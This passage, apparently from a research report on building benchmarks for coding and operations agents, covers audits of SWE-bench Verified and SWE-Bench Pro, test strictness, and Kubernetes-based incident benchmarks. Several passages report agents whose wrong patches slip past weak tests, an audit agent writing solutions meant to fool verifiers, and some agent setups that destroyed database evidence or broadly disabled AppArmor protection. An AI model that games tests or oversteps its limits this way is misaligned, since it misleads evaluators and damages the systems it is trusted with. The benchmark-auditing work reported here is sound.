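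Cheng and colleagues show that an environment can launch successfully and still fail many of its requirements. For each of 54 repositories, they wrote a list of weighted checks, 2,108 in total, for requirements such as an installed tool, a library version or a working build command. The final score multiplies the share of environments that launch by the average weighted share of checks that those environments pass. Dividing the published final score by the launch rate therefore gives the average for launched environments, which is about 82% for EnvAgent with Claude Opus 4 and about 43% for Codex with GPT-4.1 mini. At least one of the published figures must be wrong, because EnvAgent's final score with Gemini 2.5 Pro (66.8) is higher than its launch rate (64.8%), which the formula doesn't allow.

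Running the tests is a better check, but a defective environment can hide some of them. If a library is missing, the test program may be unable to load the files that use it, and the environment will look perfect if all the remaining tests pass. To address this, Pan and colleagues first established how many tests each of 200 Python repositories contains. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, made three independent attempts at each repository. An attempt counted only if the agent had left the repository's code unchanged and repeated searches found the same number of tests. The largest accepted count became the standard for that repository. Because the standard is the number of tests that load, an environment can match it and still fail many of them.

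The most relevant check for a code-repair task is whether its tests fail before the reference fix and pass after it. SWE-bench's builders used this check to select tasks. Many environments meet only the second condition, which shows that the software runs but not that the tests detect the bug. With MEnvAgent, the tests passed after the fix in 49.0% of tasks, but only 38.4% met both conditions. Guo, Wang and colleagues compared test results before and after the fix in 1,030 environments that SWE-Factory had marked as finished. In 252 of them, about a quarter, the tests did not change from failing to passing, presumably because most of these test scripts also passed on the unrepaired code.

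In another 60 cases, the tests failed before the fix only because they could not load, for instance because they import a function that the fix creates. Guo, Wang and colleagues recommend discarding such cases, as Jimenez and colleagues did for SWE-bench, since an agent cannot guess the function's name. Li and colleagues keep them, because in a compiled language a missing function can stop the whole project from building, and the tests can still check whether the function is correct. Their tests may therefore reject some good solutions that use a different name.

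### How well agents now do this work

In late 2025, Fu and colleagues tested ten models on Multi-Docker-Eval's 334 issues. The issues come from 40 moderately popular repositories, none larger than 100 MB, in nine languages. The agent receives the repository, the problem description and the reference fix. It must produce a working image and a test script that fails before the fix and passes after it. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of the issues running in SWE-Factory's four-agent system.

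Across all the models, 36% of attempts failed while building the image. In another 18%, the agents produced no usable test script, and in 13% the script passed even on the unrepaired code. Only 3% failed because a dependency was missing from an image that had built. Success averaged 54.5% for Go, which has a uniform system for dependencies and tests, but none of the ten models exceeded 15% for Java. Difficult dependencies explain only some of the failures, since agents succeeded in just 39% of attempts on the 67 issues where a standard command was enough to install everything.

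On this benchmark, DockSmith scored 39.7% in April 2026, slightly above the best earlier result and with a much smaller model. Other systems report far higher figures on other tests. RepoLaunch built 78.9% of its 152 tasks with GPT-5, and 90.8% when Li and colleagues switched to Claude Sonnet 5. Evidently, a better model can do much of what these systems once needed special machinery for.

At least in popular projects, more candidate tasks are now lost because no test changes from failing to passing than because the software can't be installed. Li and colleagues ran RepoLaunch on 3,320 recent GitHub issues in six languages or language families, after removing those with unreliable descriptions. The system failed to build 622 of them, and for another 280 it could not produce working rebuild commands or readable test results. A further 1,341 dropped out because no test changed from failing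 to passing. Li and colleagues attribute most of these 1,341 losses to the pull requests, many of which contain no such test. On benchmark tasks known to have one, the system found it in 92% of the cases that reached this stage. The remaining 1,077 issues became tasks.

It is harder to say whether specialised systems still outperform general coding agents. In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported that EnvAgent built an average of 43.5 working environments out of 54, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code running the same four models. They chose old models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, so that a strong model would not mask the effect of the scaffold. The general agents also received a single prompt asking for a Dockerfile, and on average they stopped after 23 to 84 seconds, often sooner than a large project can compile. EnvAgent ran each Dockerfile, read the errors and revised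 it, which took 12 to 43 minutes on average. With Claude Opus 4, it cost $10.50 per repository, compared with 58 cents for Claude Code. The experiment is good evidence that it helps an agent to test and repair its work, but weak evidence that a general agent with the same time and instructions would do worse.

Pan and colleagues found a smaller gap. Their system, Graph2Env, keeps an explicit map of a project's requirements and which of them the environment already meets. It successfully built 81.0% of the 200 Python repositories, compared with 71.5% for Claude Code. With a strong model and several attempts, Claude Code had also produced the certified environments used for the test counts, so a general agent was able to load tests from every repository in the set.

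Some of the remaining failures come from limited resources. In C and C++, 61% of RepoLaunch's failed builds ran out of time or memory, and Li and colleagues expect that more of both would fix most of them. Projects whose tests need a separate database or container server account for up to 10% of the failures, depending on the language. Li and colleagues consider these the hardest case, because a code-repair task normally has to fit in one container.

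## Do the tests accept correct fixes and reject wrong ones?

A test suite can reject a correct fix, which lowers the agent's score, or pass a wrong one, which raises it. A test is *too strict* if it requires something that the instruction leaves open, and *too weak* if it lets a defect through. Running the tests before and after applying the reference fix catches few of these errors, because it doesn't show how the tests treat any other solution.

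Tests from a pull request are prone to rejecting correct fixes and accepting wrong ones because developers write them to confirm that a fix they already have works. No other solution has to pass, so a test may depend on a name or wording that the developer has just chosen. It can also leave a lot unchecked because the project's maintainers read the code before they merge it. A benchmark has no such review and uses the tests alone to judge patches that the developer never saw.

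The effect on a score depends on how good the agent is. Suppose an agent correctly solves a share *t* of the tasks, and the tests reject a share *r* of correct patches and accept a share *a* of wrong ones. Its score is then

*s* = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*.

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, estimated both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 randomly chosen tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. The benchmark's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. At those rates, an agent that solves 20% of the tasks would score 22%, but one that solves 80% would score only 62.5%. Tests that reject correct patches therefore distort scores more as agents improve. This calculation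 assumes that errors are equally likely on every task, but flawed tests are most common among the tasks that agents fail.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the instruction never described, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

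OpenAI selected these tasks because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. That share is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. The tests for those tasks evidently accept at least one solution a model can find, but they could still accept wrong ones.

The task pylint-4551 has one of the strict tests. Pylint checks Python code and includes a tool, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. In the user's example, the code declares `a` as text, so the diagram should have shown `a : String`. The developer's fix added a function named `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by that name. If an agent reads the type hints correctly but gives its function another name, the test file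 stops with an import error before any test runs. Neither SWE-bench's filter for missing names nor OpenAI's 2024 review excluded the task.

The other main flaw is that hidden tests can check for changes the instruction doesn't mention, as in the task sympy-18199. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. A user reported that the function leaves out the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. The developer's pull request fixed this along with two other issues, and extended the function to values of *p* that are not prime. The task's instruction contains only the report about the missing zero, but the hidden tests cover all three issues. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing zero correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. When a model passes tests like these, it may have guessed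 the missing requirements, inferred them from the repository or, as OpenAI found for some tasks in the same audit, remembered them from training.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its revision

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents based on Codex then examined each flagged task several times, with access to the repository and its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) were judged broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each of the 286 tasks, and 249 (34.1%) were judged broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

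OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests demand details of the implementation that the instruction doesn't mention.
- Underspecified instructions omit requirements that the tests enforce and that a developer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.
- Misleading instructions contradict the tests or point towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose instruction asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

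The engineers' judgments overlapped with the agents' categories in 74% of cases. They differed most on low coverage, which the engineers named as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents for 4.1%. The agents may have noticed fewer weak tests because these tests don't produce failed attempts to investigate.

Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on the public tasks, so even if they solved every sound task, they must also have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones, through weak tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the fix.

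OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro five months after making it. It named no replacement, but asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) objects that OpenAI published its conclusions but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or exclude the broken tasks and recompute scores.

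Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, in effect responded by revising it. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Their own audits flagged 200 tasks, by coincidence the same number as OpenAI's, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags. The engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often flags for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

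The engineers' rule was that if a hidden test checks a behaviour that the reference fix adds, the instruction must state that behaviour, but not how to program it. They never changed a test to match an instruction. One task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac, and its instruction originally told agents to use the name of the application's folder if no other name was readable. Agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Once the instruction said to remove the `.app` ending, all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before. For each such repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new instruction alone. The engineers accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

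The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. About half of the 480 had defects in the grading scripts or the container. For example, many scripts ran a whole project's tests when only one package mattered, which could use up the memory. The categories closest to OpenAI's are unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests, which account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark.

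On the revised benchmark, the best system resolves 99.4% of the tasks, and at least one frontier model solves each task. This is strong evidence that the tests no longer reject all good solutions, but weaker evidence that they reject bad ones. When Dan and colleagues ran agents to find flawed tasks, they examined only the failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that pass. They found some weak tests by reading them. In a task about a new cache, the tests checked only how it handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything would have passed. The engineers wrote no new tests and discarded 33 of the 34 tasks in this category.

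### How many tests are too strict?

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked every task in both benchmarks for overly strict tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instruction and tests and judged whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task was flagged only if both models thought that at least one of those fixes would fail. On tasks already known to be sound or to have overly strict tests, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Across the full benchmarks, it flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

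One flagged task concerns a Django form field for dates that crashed when given an enormous year. The issue requires only a fix for the crash, but the test requires the exact output `0-0-0`. An agent could reasonably return the submitted values unchanged, as the field already does with other invalid dates, and would then fail the test.

The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified resolve 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks could simply be harder. To check, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass with the reference fix. 61% of the patches passed the loosened tests.

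Loosening any test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed patches then passed, mostly from five tasks. The difference between this rate and the rate for flagged tests supports the flags, but it doesn't prove that each rescued patch is correct. One loosened Pylint test accepts any absolute path that mentions Pylint, including wrong ones. If every rescued patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit.

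*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applies a stricter standard of proof to SWE-Gym, a collection of mined tasks for training. It counts a task as flawed only if the tests reject an agent's alternative fix that models judge to be correct. By that standard, 1,091 of 2,265 tasks have overly strict tests. Epoch AI estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are invalid.

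| Auditor | Benchmark | Share flawed | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | SWE-bench Verified | 5–10% | Invalid tasks of any kind |
| OpenAI | SWE-bench Verified | at least 16% | Flaws found in the 138 tasks that o3 often failed |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | Strict tests only, according to two models |
| OpenAI | SWE-Bench Pro | 27% or 34% | Four kinds of flaw, according to agents with a researcher or to engineers |
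| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 26% | Unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | Strict tests only, according to two models |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | SWE-Gym | 48% | Strict tests only, each with a rejected alternative |

Much of the disagreement is about what a developer should be able to work out. Epoch AI notes that its estimate falls towards 5% if reviewers rely more on each repository's conventions. Aggarwal and Hu's judges never see the repository, and they flag a task if any reasonable fix would fail, even if most developers would make the choice the test expects, so their figures are likely at the high end. Still, every audit of SWE-Bench Pro in the table finds flaws in at least a quarter of the tasks.

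### Wrong fixes that pass

A wrong patch that passes the tests is harder to notice than a patch that fails, because it looks like any other success. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, therefore examined 877 patches that had passed on SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from CodeStory, Learn-by-interact and OpenHands, three agents of that period.

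The researchers first ran all of each project's tests, instead of only the test files that the original developer had edited. This showed that 7.8% of the patches were wrong and lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points on average. Builders can easily do the same, but they have to leave out style tests, such as checks for stray spaces at the ends of lines.

Next, they looked for errors that no existing test would reveal. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the agent's patch, the reference fix and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with the patch or the fix but not both. PatchDiff runs each new test 20 times on both versions to exclude unstable results. It found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the reference fixes.

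In one of these cases, a SymPy user turned off automatic evaluation, which leaves expressions unsimplified, and then got an error about imaginary coordinates when creating the point (1, 2). With evaluation off, SymPy's check for an imaginary part flagged every number. The reference fix changes the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so the user's example works and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy also accepts points with imaginary coordinates.

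A patch can behave differently from the reference fix and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and found 22 wrong and 4 correct. They could not decide on the other 51, because the issue didn't specify what the program should do where the patches differed. From the 22 they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%.

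These figures come from older agents, but the problem is not limited to them. Aggarwal and Hu describe a later project, SWE-ABS, which strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified by generating plausible but wrong patches and writing tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the 30 best submissions.

The 51 undecided patches show why a builder cannot fix both errors by changing the tests alone. If the issue leaves a question open, a test that requires one answer may reject a legitimate solution, and a test that ignores the question may pass a bad one. The builder has to settle the question in the instruction, which is difficult to do afterwards. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* reports 588 attempts to add a missing requirement to an instruction without revealing the solution, of which only 184 passed a second audit.

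### New tasks with tests to match

The 113 tasks in Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, require new work on 91 active open-source projects and are not taken from past pull requests. Epoch AI notes that the solutions never become part of those projects. A person writes a verifier for each task. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the verifier accepts any solution with the right observable behaviour, whatever its functions are called.

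*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* quotes a task that asks the agent to extend the programming language ABS so that `value[start:end:step]` can pick out, say, every second letter of a text. A verifier can run a short ABS program and compare the output, regardless of how the agent implemented the feature, so the instruction doesn't need to list internal names. VentureBeat reports that DeepSWE's instructions average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of SWE-Bench Pro's, although the solutions need about five times as much code.

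Writing verifiers by hand takes human labour, which keeps DeepSWE small, and it doesn't guarantee that the verifiers work. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the benchmark's 113 reference solutions days after its release, and 4 failed their own verifiers. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were wrong, the tests unstable or the environments out of date. All 113 had failed in Kim's first run because Kim's machine lacked a Docker component.

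Tests that don't prescribe a particular implementation may also check too little. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of DeepSWE and two other benchmarks, in which an agent read the verifiers and wrote solutions designed to fool them. Of the 158 confirmed defects, 91 made a verifier too lenient and 29 made one too strict. The counts combine all three benchmarks, so they don't give an error rate for DeepSWE.

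Builders can check before release whether tests reject correct fixes or accept wrong ones. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that writes tests for tasks taken from developers' conversations with coding agents. The system refines the tests using deliberately damaged versions of the program, which the tests should reject, and the work of a solver that attempts the task blind, which they should accept if it is correct.

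### Tests adapted to each submission

In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a second agent, the *validation agent*, writes some of the tests after the first agent has finished. It reads the submitted solution and writes tests that fit it, following a recipe from a human expert. The recipe can specify a behaviour to test without naming the function that implements it, because the validation agent can find that function in the submission.

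This allows much shorter instructions. Snorkel AI gives the example of a SWE-Bench Pro task about adding Google Books to Open Library. The original instruction has 6,008 characters and includes about 39 names from the code. Snorkel AI's version has 639 characters and includes none of these names, which leaves the design to the agent.

But two submissions to the same task no longer get identical tests. If one passes and the other fails, the validation agent may have tested the second more thoroughly or made a mistake. Unlike a fixed set of tests, this method also needs extra model calls for each evaluation, and its scores could shift if the validation model later changes.

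Snorkel AI's headline score measures code quality as well as correctness. A "tasteful solve" must pass the fixed verifiers and the validation agent's tests, then meet minimum scores for qualities such as following the project's usual practices and avoiding bloated code. Claude Opus 4.8 leads the published table with 24.0%, but some of the other 76% of its solutions may work and fall short only on quality.

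### Comparison with an existing program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, so the agent can look up the expected behaviour for itself. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg.

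An agent with access to the source code writes the tests by running the original program and recording its output. It measures which lines of the source code the tests reach and adds tests for the lines they miss. Each test must pass reliably on the original and fail on a dummy program. A further check flags weak tests, such as those that verify only the exit code, and the agent revises them. The median task has 770 tests.

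This largely removes the problem of unstated requirements, because the agent can run the original with any input and see what it should produce. Yang and colleagues also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option. Their evidence that the tests reject wrong solutions is less direct. The generated tests run about as much of the code as the projects' own tests do, for example 82% in both cases for jq, a data-processing tool. But a test can run a line of code without detecting that its result is wrong.

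The method works only if a correct program already exists and its output is predictable. It also measures a different skill, since the agent builds a program from scratch instead of understanding and changing someone else's code. And where the original has a bug, a faithful test will pass only programs that reproduce it. None of the nine models Yang and colleagues tried passed every test on any task, and the best passed 95% of the tests on only 3% of tasks.

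Because so few solutions are complete, the share of tests passed is more informative than the number of complete solutions, but it depends on which behaviours the tests repeat. *ProgramBench Vetted*, a rebuild of the benchmark by the company Vetto, set out to correct faults including duplicated tests, defective environments and unfair tests. Vetto generates tests in up to 15 separate attempts with five models, removes the duplicates, and has other agents look for ways to cheat. Human reviewers decide the ambiguous cases and approve each task. The finished set has 50 tasks.

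## Why can an operations task not be packaged like a code repair?

A code-repair task fits in a small folder that any compatible harness can run. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, packages 89 tasks this way, ranging from compiling programs and training models to configuring systems. Each task has a written instruction, a container environment, tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) identifies Harbor as the official evaluation harness.

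Harbor's *Overview* sets out the current format:

- `instruction.md` is the text that the agent receives.
- `environment/` contains the build instructions for the container, often a Dockerfile.
- `solution/` contains a script that carries out the reference fix.
- `tests/` contains a script that checks the result and writes a score to a file.
- `task.toml` sets limits on time, memory and processors.

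Harbor starts the environment, lets the agent work in it, runs the test script there and shuts the environment down. The image does not include the test files, which the harness copies into the environment later. Developers using the older Terminal-Bench format sometimes built the test files into the image by accident, according to Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench*.

The Django username check would fit this format easily. All the relevant state is in one file system, which doesn't change while the model is thinking. The agent can undo a bad edit by restoring the old file, and the test script can read the result as soon as the agent stops. A builder can't count on any of this with a running service.

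### What a running system changes

| | Code repair | Operations task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files in one repository | Settings, queues and data across many services and databases |
| While the agent thinks | Nothing changes | Traffic, retries and restarts continue |
| Starting point | A description of the wanted behaviour | Symptoms, such as an alert |
| Evidence | Source code and test output | Metrics, logs and traces |
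| Mistakes | The agent can restore the old files | Some actions destroy data for good |
| Valid repairs | Different patches to the code | Changes to settings, code, data or capacity |
| Success | The tests pass once | The service stays healthy under load and after a restart |

Because the state is spread out, the builder has to assemble a system instead of freezing one image. The largest application in Incident-Arena, a chat service modelled on Slack, runs in 47 pods. Fu and colleagues have to start its services, fill the databases and set up the network before each trial. They start the agent's one-hour clock only when every part reports it is ready, so a slow start doesn't use up the agent's time.

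The system also keeps changing during that hour. In 15 of the 20 Incident-Arena tasks, the failure develops while the application is running, rather than being present at the start. The builder therefore has to supply steady traffic for as long as the agent works. In a code repair, a time limit mainly caps the cost, but in a live system the time taken can also change the problem, because a slow model may face a longer queue or more corrupted records than a fast one.

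An alert signals a problem but doesn't specify how the system should behave. The instructions in SWE-Bench Pro list the required behaviour, but someone building an operations task has to get that standard from somewhere else. Fu and colleagues first run each application without a fault and record its normal response times, error rates and other measurements. A repair has to bring the system back within limits based on these values.

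The fault may be far from the symptom. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ticket-booking application in which payments fail. The agent has to look up which services the payment service depends on, pick out the order service and read its logs, which show that a database is rejecting all writes. To make this search possible, the builder has to install monitoring programs and make sure they record evidence of the fault. The supporting software can require more pods than the application itself. Incident-Arena's tasks on ERPNext, a program for running a business, use 10 pods for the application and 14 for monitoring, simulated users, the agent and other parts of the benchmark.

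Even inspecting a system can damage it. In one task from *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to recover a database whose latest changes exist only in a separate log file. Opening the database before copying that file can trigger an automatic clean-up that deletes the changes. Of the 18 combinations of scaffold and model tested, 13 destroyed evidence this way at least once. The builder therefore needs a rule for handling ruined environments. *InfraBench* rebuilds the system for every attempt and gives zero points if the agent leaves it too damaged for the verifier to run.

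There are often several ways to restore a service. In the web shop, an agent could correct the forwarding setting or make the cart program listen on the other port. A verifier that compares settings with the reference fix would reject the second repair, so it has to test whether customers can fill their carts. A repair that restores the service can still have unacceptable side effects. While agents were installing the storage system Ceph on seven machines, a rule in AppArmor, a Linux security feature, blocked the installation. Some dealt with only that rule, while two of the combinations switched off the protection broadly. The builder has to decide in advance which side effects to reject and check for them.

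Finally, a repair can work at first but fail later. If an agent changes the network settings of a running machine but doesn't save them in the machine's configuration, the repair is lost at the next restart. The environment therefore has to keep running after the agent finishes, so that the verifier can watch the service or restart it.

### A cluster inside a sandbox

Many developers run their agents in *sandboxes*, isolated environments that a cloud provider starts on request. According to Harbor's documentation, most of these providers support only environments defined by a Dockerfile. They don't support Docker Compose, a common way to start several containers together, so even a task with a web server and a separate database may need a different provider or a redesign.

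Kubernetes is even harder to support because it normally needs privileges that providers usually withhold. It needs them to start its own containers and set up the network between them. But containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program with these privileges could interfere with the machine or with other customers' containers.

Fu and colleagues found that popular agent sandboxes lacked the privileged containers they needed. For each trial, they therefore rent a fresh virtual machine with its own kernel, eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. They start a new cluster on it with K3s, a lightweight version of Kubernetes. They also had to modify Harbor to work with Kubernetes. Their task folder still contains an instruction, a reference solution and a hidden verifier, but a Kubernetes deployment description replaces the single Dockerfile.

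Epoch AI completed 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks in 62 minutes on one computer with 128 GB of memory. That computer has enough memory for only four of Incident-Arena's virtual machines at a time, so 500 trials would take about 125 hours if each used its full hour, not counting the time to start the clusters.

Sysbox, which the K3s documentation (2025) describes, may be a cheaper option. It runs containers that behave more like virtual machines, and K3s can run inside them without privileged mode. However, Sysbox officially supports only one of the programs that manage containers for Kubernetes, so a sandbox provider would have to set up its machines with that program.

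Some tasks need more than one virtual machine. Seven of InfraBench's 12 tasks run on clusters of virtual machines, and four run on physical servers. In one of the physical-server tasks, the agent has to restore a server's power through its remote-management hardware, which a container doesn't have.

### Benchmarks between the two kinds

Three benchmarks from 2026 combine features of code repair and operations. They suggest that, for the agent, the two kinds of task differ in degree, since most of the differences in the table above can occur separately, even inside one container. For the person building the environment, tasks that need a cluster or several machines differ more sharply from the rest.

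| Benchmark | Task | Number | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DevOps-Gym | Build and configuration | 54 | 51.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| DevOps-Gym | Monitoring | about 30 | 20.6% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| DevOps-Gym | Issue repair | 310 | 23.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| DevOps-Gym | Test writing | 310 | 13.9% | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| DevOps-Gym | All four in sequence | 14 | 0% | Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini |
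| APEX-SWE | Integration | 100 | 50.7% | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| APEX-SWE | Observability | 100 | 31.7% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| InfraBench | Deployment and recovery | 12 | 77.8% of attempts perfect | Claude Fable 5 |

The models are of different ages, so the results can't show which benchmark is harder.

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) converted all the tasks in *DevOps-Gym* to the Terminal-Bench format. The tasks come from more than 30 Java and Go projects. In the build tasks, the agent does work such as repairing a project that no longer compiles or moving a project from one build tool to another. The issue-repair tasks follow the SWE-bench method. The test-writing tasks use the same issues, but the agent has to write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the repaired code. The benchmark includes operations work that fits this format and leaves out infrastructure management, because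 Kubernetes clusters and cloud services change, which makes tasks difficult to create and grade.

Their monitoring tasks suggest that one container is enough to test whether an agent can follow a changing system. An application with a defect such as a memory leak runs in the container, and the agent can't see its source code. The agent has to watch the system with standard commands such as `top`, which lists running programs and the resources they use, and write the type of problem in a file. The defects take 5 to 15 minutes to show up. In 37% of the failures that Tang and colleagues analysed, the agent had measured once instead of continuously, and in another 11% it had measured too rarely to catch brief spikes. But the best score of 20.6% means little, because the instruction defines only five types of problem, and an agent that picked one at random would do about as well.

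The zero for the full sequence is also weak evidence for Tang and colleagues' conclusion that agents can't carry information from stage to stage. Each of these tasks requires the agent to repair the build, identify a problem in the running program, fix it in the code and write a test. If the stages were independent and as hard as the separate tasks, the best agent would complete 0.519 × 0.206 × 0.239 × 0.139, or about 0.35%, of the sequences. It would therefore most likely complete none of the 14 tasks, even if joining the stages added no difficulty.

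The scores also don't show a clear divide between code and operations. The best agent did about as well on monitoring as on issue repair, and much better on builds. Scores vary more than this within code repair alone. With the OpenHands scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 70.4% of SWE-bench Verified but 23.9% of the Java and Go issues. Tang and colleagues suspect this gap exists because models have seen more Python in training, and partly because of contamination.

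*APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al., 2026) changes two other features, the number of services and the source of evidence. In its integration tasks, the agent connects running services, such as a customer database, an online shop and a simulated version of Amazon's cloud. The tests then query these services to check the results. One task required a program that finds products running low and emails an alert. GPT-5.2 Codex's program sent the email but listed three products instead of six. It passed five of the seven tests, so it failed the task.

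The average success rate was 39.5% on tasks with one service and 18.6% on tasks with two or more. This fits the idea that difficulty grows gradually as state spreads across more services, although those tasks probably also require more work. The two rates imply an average of about 30%, but the published integration scores average 37%, so these rates may come from a different set of runs.

Observability means working out the condition of a system from its telemetry. For their observability tasks, Kottamasu and colleagues took real GitHub issues and their fixes, as SWE-bench does, but moved much of the evidence into logs and chat messages. For each task, engineers wrote 500 to 1,000 lines of ordinary log entries and hid 10 to 20 lines with symptoms of the bug among them. Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests check the repair. The agent has to search telemetry, but the logs don't change in response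 to its actions, and it still submits a patch.

Agents had trouble searching the logs. Poor handling of logs and other context was the most common category of failure, at 38%. In one task, Claude Opus 4.5's first query returned 15,729 characters, and it narrowed the search to 264 characters that contained the relevant error. DeepSeek V3.2 made one broad query, ignored a warning that the output was incomplete and edited files based on the partial data. The size of the reference fixes, which change at least 100 lines in three or more files, may also contribute to the lower scores on observability.

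Gao and colleagues went further than Tang and colleagues. Their benchmark, InfraBench, includes tasks such as installing Ceph, removing a crashed server from a database cluster and repairing settings that have drifted apart. Migration and redesign tasks are planned but are not part of the results. Each verifier makes several checks, and most scores are a weighted share of the checks passed. A check that a fraction *p* of attempts pass has the weight (1 − *p*) + 0.1, so the checks that the fewest attempts pass count most. By this measure, the 18 combinations have average scores between 45.5% and 89.2%.

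Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of the checks on whether the repair survived a restart or similar event, and 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. Testing only whether the system worked, as in a code repair, would have missed much of this unfinished work. But the three groups of checks come from different tasks, and the cleanup checks come from only two. One of these is based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a central registry and users lost access to data. Agents often restored access but left a marker that showed the incident as still open, and they passed only 1 of the 54 checks for this. Some of these failures may be due to an unclear instruction, just as overly strict tests cause some failures in code benchmarks.

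The hardest tasks to build were not always the hardest to solve. Nearly every combination restored the server's power, a task that needs physical hardware. The database task with the fragile log file, which Gao and colleagues adapted from Terminal-Bench, runs in a single container, but only five of the 18 combinations had a perfect average on it.

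## How are a running system and its failures built for a benchmark?

Jimenez and colleagues collected SWE-bench's bugs, fixes and tests from GitHub. Operations engineers have no comparable archive, so, as Clark and colleagues point out, benchmark builders have to construct both the system and each failure. They set up a working service, keep it under load, break it in a known way, then hand it to the agent.

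### Demonstration applications and real products

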